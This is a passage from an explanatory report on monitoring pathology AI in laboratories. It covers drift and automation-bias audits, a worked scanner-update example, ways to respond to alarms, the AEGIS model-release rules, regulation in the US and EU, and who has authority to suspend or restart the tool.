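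For cases that nobody reads, the hospital would need a random audit like the one that Nash and colleagues propose for chest X-rays, and the sampling plan has to keep up with changes in the patients. Kore and colleagues give the example of an audit of 90 men and 10 women, with seven wrong alerts among the men and two among the women. The overall error rate is 9%. If 90% of patients are later women but the hospital keeps auditing 90 men and 10 women, the audit will still show 9% although the true rate is 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't match its own counts.)

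The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent. Suppose 200 slides come from 50 patients, four from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between slides from the same patient. They provide only as much information about an average as 80 independent slides. A test that ignored the correlation would give a false alarm more than 20% of the time instead of 5%. Using one slide per patient avoids this problem.

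### Testing an agreement monitor

To test an agreement monitor, researchers need to change how pathologists use the AI. They also need to check that the monitor can distinguish this change from harmless causes of rising agreement. The table gives an example of each.

| | AI correct | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
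| Pathologists check less | 90% | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| The AI improves | 95% | 95% | 20% | 91.3% |

A chart of agreement alone can't distinguish these two changes. It would also be slow, because an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 91.5% requires about 490 cases, which the English hospital would take six months to report.

A laboratory can begin with a simulation based on its own records:

1. Select past cases for which it has the pathologist's opinion before seeing the AI output, the final decision and an expert diagnosis.
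2. Choose a start date at random. After that date, change some of the decisions in which the pathologist correctly overrode the AI, so that the record shows an acceptance.
3. Increase the share of changed decisions gradually, because trust in the AI is likely to build up over time.
4. Run the monitor and record the delay before it signals.
5. Repeat this many times with different dates and different pathologists.
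6. Repeat it again with harmless changes, such as easier cases or a better AI, and count the false alarms.

The simulation gives the monitor's power and delay for a known change, but real pathologists may not change as the simulation assumes. For example, a pathologist might accept wrong grades but still check for missed cancers.

Experiments with pathologists can test whether a monitor detects when they check AI outputs less carefully. Researchers could randomly assign pathologists to two groups and show one group a long run of correct outputs first, as in the mammography experiment on automation bias. Both groups would then read the same old cases, some with deliberately wrong outputs. Researchers need the wrong outputs to confirm that the first group checks less. If it doesn't, the experiment contains no fault for the monitor to detect.

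Review sessions with known-wrong outputs, described earlier, are much more sensitive than overall agreement. Suppose a laboratory includes 12 wrong outputs in a session and raises an alarm if pathologists accept six or more. If they normally accept 20% of wrong outputs, the chance of a false alarm is 2%. If they now accept 60%, the chance of an alarm is 84%. These figures assume that the 12 decisions are independent, so they shouldn't all come from the same pathologist.

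Pathologists who know they are taking part in a test may check more carefully than usual, so a review session could miss a problem that exists in routine work. A single session is also too short to show how habits develop. In FAMOS, Luis and colleagues followed readers for three months but didn't introduce a known change in the readers' behaviour, so the study can't show whether its charts would detect one.

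## From an alarm to its cause and a response

An alarm indicates that something has changed, but the right response depends on the cause. If a scanner update has lowered every score, a lower threshold may restore the missing flags. But if the scores fell because a new clinic sends healthier patients, lowering the threshold would only add false positives.

Many alarms are false, so staff first check whether the change persists in the next day's cases. They should also save the raw monitoring data straight away because some systems delete it, as FAMOS did after 30 days. They can then look up what else changed around the date of the alarm, such as the scanner software, stain batch, referring clinics, model version or grading criteria.

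### Patterns and their likely causes

| Likely cause | Incoming slides | AI outputs | Agreement | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner software update | Abrupt change on one scanner | Scores and positive calls change on that scanner | May fall, often days later | Rescan stored slides and compare the scores |
| New stain batch | Change on all scanners at once | May change on all scanners | May fall | Stain new sections from a stored block |
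| New referral clinic | Change only in that clinic's cases | Share of positive calls changes | Similar to before within positive and negative cases | Repeat the comparison without that clinic |
| Model update | Images unchanged | Abrupt change on every scanner | Rises or falls | Run both versions on the same stored images |
| Revised grading criteria | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls for grades, mostly in one direction | Have an expert grade old cases by both sets of criteria |
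| Readers accept outputs without checking | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises | Compare with blinded reads and test with known-wrong outputs |
| New laboratory information system | Missing or wrong case details | Missing results or errors in nearly every case | Falls sharply | Trace a few cases from slide to report |

The last row is usually the easiest to recognise. Matthew Hanna, who chairs the AI committee of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), told Albert (2025) that a new information system can cause large errors that pathologists notice in almost every case. Small changes in patients, stains or reagents are harder to notice, especially if the model's results drift gradually.

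A new clinic can shift the model's scores in much the same way as a scanner update if all the clinic's slides go through one scanner. To tell the two causes apart, staff can rescan slides from the established clinics on that scanner. If the model's scores for those slides have changed, the new clinic's patients can't be the whole explanation.

A model update can also look like a scanner update if the laboratory monitors the model's own features, because a new version may compute different features from the same image. To tell them apart, the laboratory can first run the current model on old image files and compare the results with the recorded scores. Any difference comes from the model or its settings. The laboratory can then rescan the same glass slides. If the old files still get their old scores but the new scans don't, the change comes from the scanner.

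According to Albert, the University of Pittsburgh runs daily controls on a tool that measures immunohistochemistry stains. It also checks several models monthly against their original output, and aims to test them at least every six months on cases with known answers. A control that uses stored image files can reveal a change in the model but not in the scanner. To detect both, staff need to rescan a control slide each time.

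In the agreement figures, a strict new pathologist can look like a change in grading criteria. Splitting the figures by pathologist usually distinguishes the two, unless only a few people grade the cases. When two changes happen in the same week, such as a new scanner and a new model version, the records may not be enough to separate their effects. Laboratories can avoid this by making one change at a time.

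### A scanner update, worked through

Suppose a laboratory has two scanners, A and B, and each scans 60 prostate biopsies a day, with one slide per patient. Pathologists read every slide with the AI output on the screen, and the AI normally flags 45% of slides. On Monday morning, an engineer updates the software on scanner B.

On Tuesday, the input monitor signals a change in the image features from scanner B but not from scanner A. The laboratory keeps using the AI because such changes are often harmless. By Friday evening, the software has flagged 105 of the week's 300 slides from scanner B, which is 3.5 standard deviations below the normal count of about 135. Scanner A's figures haven't changed. The laboratory now hides the AI output for slides from scanner B.

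Agreement still looks normal on Friday, when pathologists have signed 160 of the 300 reports and 95% of those match the AI. They sign the other 140 the following week, and only 83% of those match. Pathologists tend to sign cases of disagreement later because, when they suspect cancer on an unflagged slide, they often order an extra stain or ask a colleague first. A chart of agreement should therefore group cases by scan date and show how many reports are still open.

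To find the cause, staff first rerun the model on old image files. The scores match the recorded ones, so the model hasn't changed. Staff then rescan 300 slides with well-established diagnoses that scanner B had scanned before the update.

| | Old scans | New scans of the same slides |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 135 | 128 | 103 |
| Benign slides flagged, out of 165 | 7 | 2 |
| Total flagged | 135 (45%) | 105 (35%) |
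| Sensitivity | 95% | 76% |
| Specificity | 96% | 99% |

Thirty slides have lost their flag and none has gained one. Nearly every score has fallen by about 0.12, while repeat scans on scanner A differ by at most 0.02. The update is clearly the cause, and it is harmful.

The laboratory must then estimate how many patients the problem affected. In the test, 10% of slides lost their flag, so about 30 of the week's 300 slides probably did too. Allowing for chance in both groups, the likely range is about 15 to 45. If the laboratory had started the rescanning test on Tuesday and hidden the output that evening, only 120 slides would have been exposed, and about 12 would have lost their flag.

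The laboratory can then identify the affected slides. It first checks that scanner A gives the same scores as scanner B did before the update, then rescans the week's 195 unflagged slides on scanner A. Suppose the software now flags 30 of them. Pathologists had already reported cancer in 23, so the missing flags did no lasting harm. They had reported the other seven as benign, so a pathologist should reread those first, mixed with other slides and without the original reports. If two contain cancer, the laboratory corrects those reports and contacts the patients' doctors immediately.

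The update did not change the output for the other 165 unflagged slides. Rereading a random 50 of them is a sensible check on the reasoning, but even if the reader finds no missed cancers, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 6%.

The reread would be much larger if the software had been clearing slides without a pathologist. The laboratory would have reported all 195 unflagged slides as benign and would now have to read every one. At the rates in the table, about 32 of them would contain cancer, including 25 that the software would have missed because of the update.

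### Choosing a response

| Response | When it is suitable | Main drawback | Evidence needed before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the AI | Harm is plausible and the cause is unknown | Pathologists lose its help | A known cause and a tested repair |
| Return to unaided reading | No repair is ready | Needs enough pathologists | The same, plus a plan for any backlog |
| Restore the old scanner setting | Tests show that the scanner is the cause | May undo other fixes in the update | Rescanned slides regain their old scores |
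| Change the threshold | Scores have moved but kept their order | Wrong if the patients have changed instead | Acceptable sensitivity and specificity on slides not used to choose it |
| Retrain the model | Scores have lost their order, or the correct diagnoses have changed | Slow, and may make older kinds of case worse | Tests on old and new kinds of case, then silent running |

A laboratory can suspend the AI for only some of its work, as in the example, where it stopped using the AI for one scanner and kept it for the other. It can also keep the software running silently to collect data for testing a repair. If the AI only assists, pathologists still read the same cases during a suspension, but without its help. If the AI clears cases, suspending it immediately gives pathologists more slides to read, so a laboratory that plans to automate needs to know in advance who would read them.

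Restoring the old scanner setting is the best repair in the example because it removes the cause. It is also quick to test. If staff rescan 100 slides and every flag matches the original, the upper limit on the share of changed flags is about 3%.

If the old setting is no longer available, the laboratory could lower the threshold for scanner B from, say, 0.50 to 0.38. Unsupervised Prediction Alignment makes a more flexible correction of the same kind. The laboratory needs a second set of slides to test either correction. If the software flags 128 of 135 cancers in that set, its true sensitivity could be from about 90% to 97%. The laboratory should ask the manufacturer before changing the threshold, because many products don't let users change it and doing so may take a product outside its authorised use.

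Retraining would be a poor choice here because it could take months and the signed reports from the affected week label two cancers as benign. A model trained on those reports would learn from the errors. Retraining makes more sense after grading criteria change, once experts have regraded enough slides. Lee (2026) distinguishes models that learn continuously from those that manufacturers retrain in batches and release under controls. Retraining in batches leaves time to find bad labels before they affect patients.

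None of these repairs helps if pathologists have stopped checking the outputs. The laboratory could hide each output until the pathologist has recorded an opinion, then repeat the test with outputs known to be wrong.

A 2026 review from another specialty, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, recommends treating every model update as a controlled change, with acceptance criteria set in advance, a recorded approval and a way to restore the previous version. After a repair, the laboratory should keep charting each scanner separately.

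### AEGIS: rules for releasing a retrained model

A manufacturer that retrains a model has to decide whether the new version is good enough to release and whether hospitals can safely keep using the old one. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) propose a system for making these two decisions separately. They tested it on health records and brain scans, not on pathology slides.

AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed set of cases that it never uses for training. It then applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

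1. Reject the new version if its performance is below a safety floor.
2. Send it for clinical review if it is only just above the floor, or too far below the first approved version.
3. Approve it conditionally, with extra monitoring, if the incoming cases have changed moderately or there are concerns about fairness or how the model reaches its answers.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm sounds if the version already in use performs badly on new cases, does clearly worse on them than on the fixed set, or if there is a very large change in the incoming data. If the alarm sounds and the decision is "Approve", a usable replacement is ready for a model that may be failing. If the decision is "Reject", neither version can be relied on, and hospitals may have to go back to working without the AI.

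The first test used a model that identifies sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the records of 20,336 intensive care patients. Afdideh and colleagues retrained it over 11 rounds. The first six rounds used data from one hospital, and AEGIS approved every version. The researchers designed the other five to produce particular decisions. In the last round, for example, they corrupted the data and many of the diagnoses. Sensitivity fell to 43%, below the minimum of 65%, and AEGIS rejected the model and raised an alarm. This shows that the rules work as written, but not that they would detect an unplanned fault.

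Two of AEGIS's decisions are hard to justify together. It sent one version for clinical review because its sensitivity, 70.2%, was 2.1 percentage points below that of the first approved version. It approved the next version, whose sensitivity was even lower at 69.7%, while raising an alarm about the model in use. The journal paper acknowledges that a simpler set of rules would have sent this version for review too. In effect, AEGIS applied a lower standard to a replacement when the model in use had triggered an alarm. A manufacturer might choose to do that, but a person should make that decision.

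The AEGIS thresholds also leave a gap between 0.70 and 0.90 in the drift score, which is the share of 34 features that differ significantly from the reference data. In the March 2026 preprint by Afdideh and colleagues, a score of 0.30 to 0.70 leads to conditional approval with extra monitoring, and a score above 0.90 raises the alarm. A score of 0.80 would do neither, although it indicates more drift than the scores that lead to extra monitoring.

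The journal paper adds a more realistic test, in which AEGIS had to distinguish new patients at the original hospital from patients at a second one. The researchers drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital. The last two columns use the lower threshold of 0.30.

| Patients in batch | AUC | Second hospital detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
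| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

In batches of 100 patients, the drift score was higher for every batch from the second hospital than for any from the first, but it never exceeded the alarm threshold of 0.90. Significance tests are more sensitive in larger samples, so a threshold that suits batches of 500 is too high for batches of 100.

The second test, from radiology, used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The researchers first trained it on scans taken after treatment, then gradually added 1,251 scans taken before surgery. On the fixed set, which contained only post-treatment scans, the Dice score peaked at 0.742 after the first 200 scans were added, then fell to 0.698 by the final round. Scores on the new scans rose as high as 0.931. AEGIS rejected the last five versions. A manufacturer that tested only on recent cases would have seen an improvement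 and might have released a model that had become worse on post-treatment scans.

The alarm in this test was less convincing. It sounded in one round because the score on new scans fell from 0.910 to 0.900. With about 200 patients in each batch, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AEGIS also needs a confirmed diagnosis for every new case it uses to measure performance, and few pathology laboratories could supply these. It calculates its drift score one feature at a time and can't detect concept drift. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* (2026), a report by the Greek news site Newsbeast, stresses that AEGIS supports decisions and has no authority to approve a product.

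### What laboratories must do

In the United States, laboratories that test patients' samples must meet federal standards known as CLIA. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) inspects many of them on the government's behalf, so the laboratories it accredits must follow its checklists. *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025) announced revised requirements for digital pathology, covering factors that may affect the quality of images and data used for diagnosis. The announcement lists no requirement specific to monitoring AI.

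Albert reports that laboratories must also validate an AI tool themselves before using it, even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it. For example, the University of Texas Medical Branch tested Ibex's prostate software on 318 of its own slides, and the software rated all 104 cancers as medium or high probability. This result is reassuring, but it is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 3% and shows only how the software performed at the time of the test.

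CAP's advice goes further than its announced requirements. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) stated that there were no formal guidelines for validating these systems and made 15 recommendations, including continued monitoring after deployment. CAP is also preparing a guide to the whole life of an AI tool, which it planned to submit to a journal in 2026. Hanna told Albert that work on formal guidelines might begin soon, but that the field hadn't yet settled how often to check a model.

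### What manufacturers must do

The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its product. The plan describes future changes to the model, how the manufacturer will test them and what results are acceptable. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans is not legally binding. These plans are optional, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may need to make a new submission.

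US reporting relies heavily on individual adverse events, so it is better suited to a missed cancer than to a gradual fall in accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about AI devices, which found that drift doesn't count as a reportable event. In the scanner example, the two missed cancers might lead to reports, but the fall in sensitivity from 95% to 76% might not. A laboratory should tell the manufacturer about such a fall anyway, since other hospitals may have installed the same update.

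The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, legally requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Software that analyses tissue samples usually falls under a separate regulation for in vitro diagnostics, which imposes similar duties and has applied since May 2022.

The EU's AI Act adds to these duties. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, explains that the Act classes many clinical systems as high-risk and requires monitoring after sale. The Act also lets manufacturers make changes they described in advance without a new conformity assessment, although Afdideh and colleagues say the EU has no full equivalent of the FDA's plans.

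Most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, which should include most pathology software. Until then, the binding duties to monitor this software come mainly from the device regulations.

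### Who may stop the tool

Before the first alarm, a laboratory needs to decide who will make "stop-the-line" decisions when a model's performance drifts. Waggoner (2026), in *Clinical AI*, previewed a conference session on this question but did not answer it. One of the speakers says that the field lacks established best practices for monitoring.

A pathologist can already overrule the AI in their own cases, but this doesn't protect colleagues' patients. Pathologists may also stop using a tool without telling anyone. Albert reports that doctors at Emory University largely ignored a radiology alert for bleeding in the brain because it kept flagging inpatients who had just had surgery. A tool that people ignore can stay switched on for months, and the laboratory may wrongly count its alerts as a safeguard.

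More people should be able to stop the tool than restart it. The pathologist or manager on duty should be able to suspend it at once, without proving that it has caused harm. If the AI only assists pathologists, an unnecessary suspension slows their work somewhat, while delaying a necessary one could lead to missed cancers. The laboratory director, who is responsible for the quality of testing under CLIA, should approve restarting the tool after seeing evidence that the repair worked.

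If the AI clears cases by itself, stopping it when there are too few readers could delay urgent diagnoses, so the person who stops it also needs the authority to reassign staff or send slides to another laboratory. The manufacturer and the hospital's IT department should be able to suspend the software too, but neither should be able to restart it without the laboratory's approval. In the scanner example, the engineer should also have had to get the laboratory's approval before installing the update.
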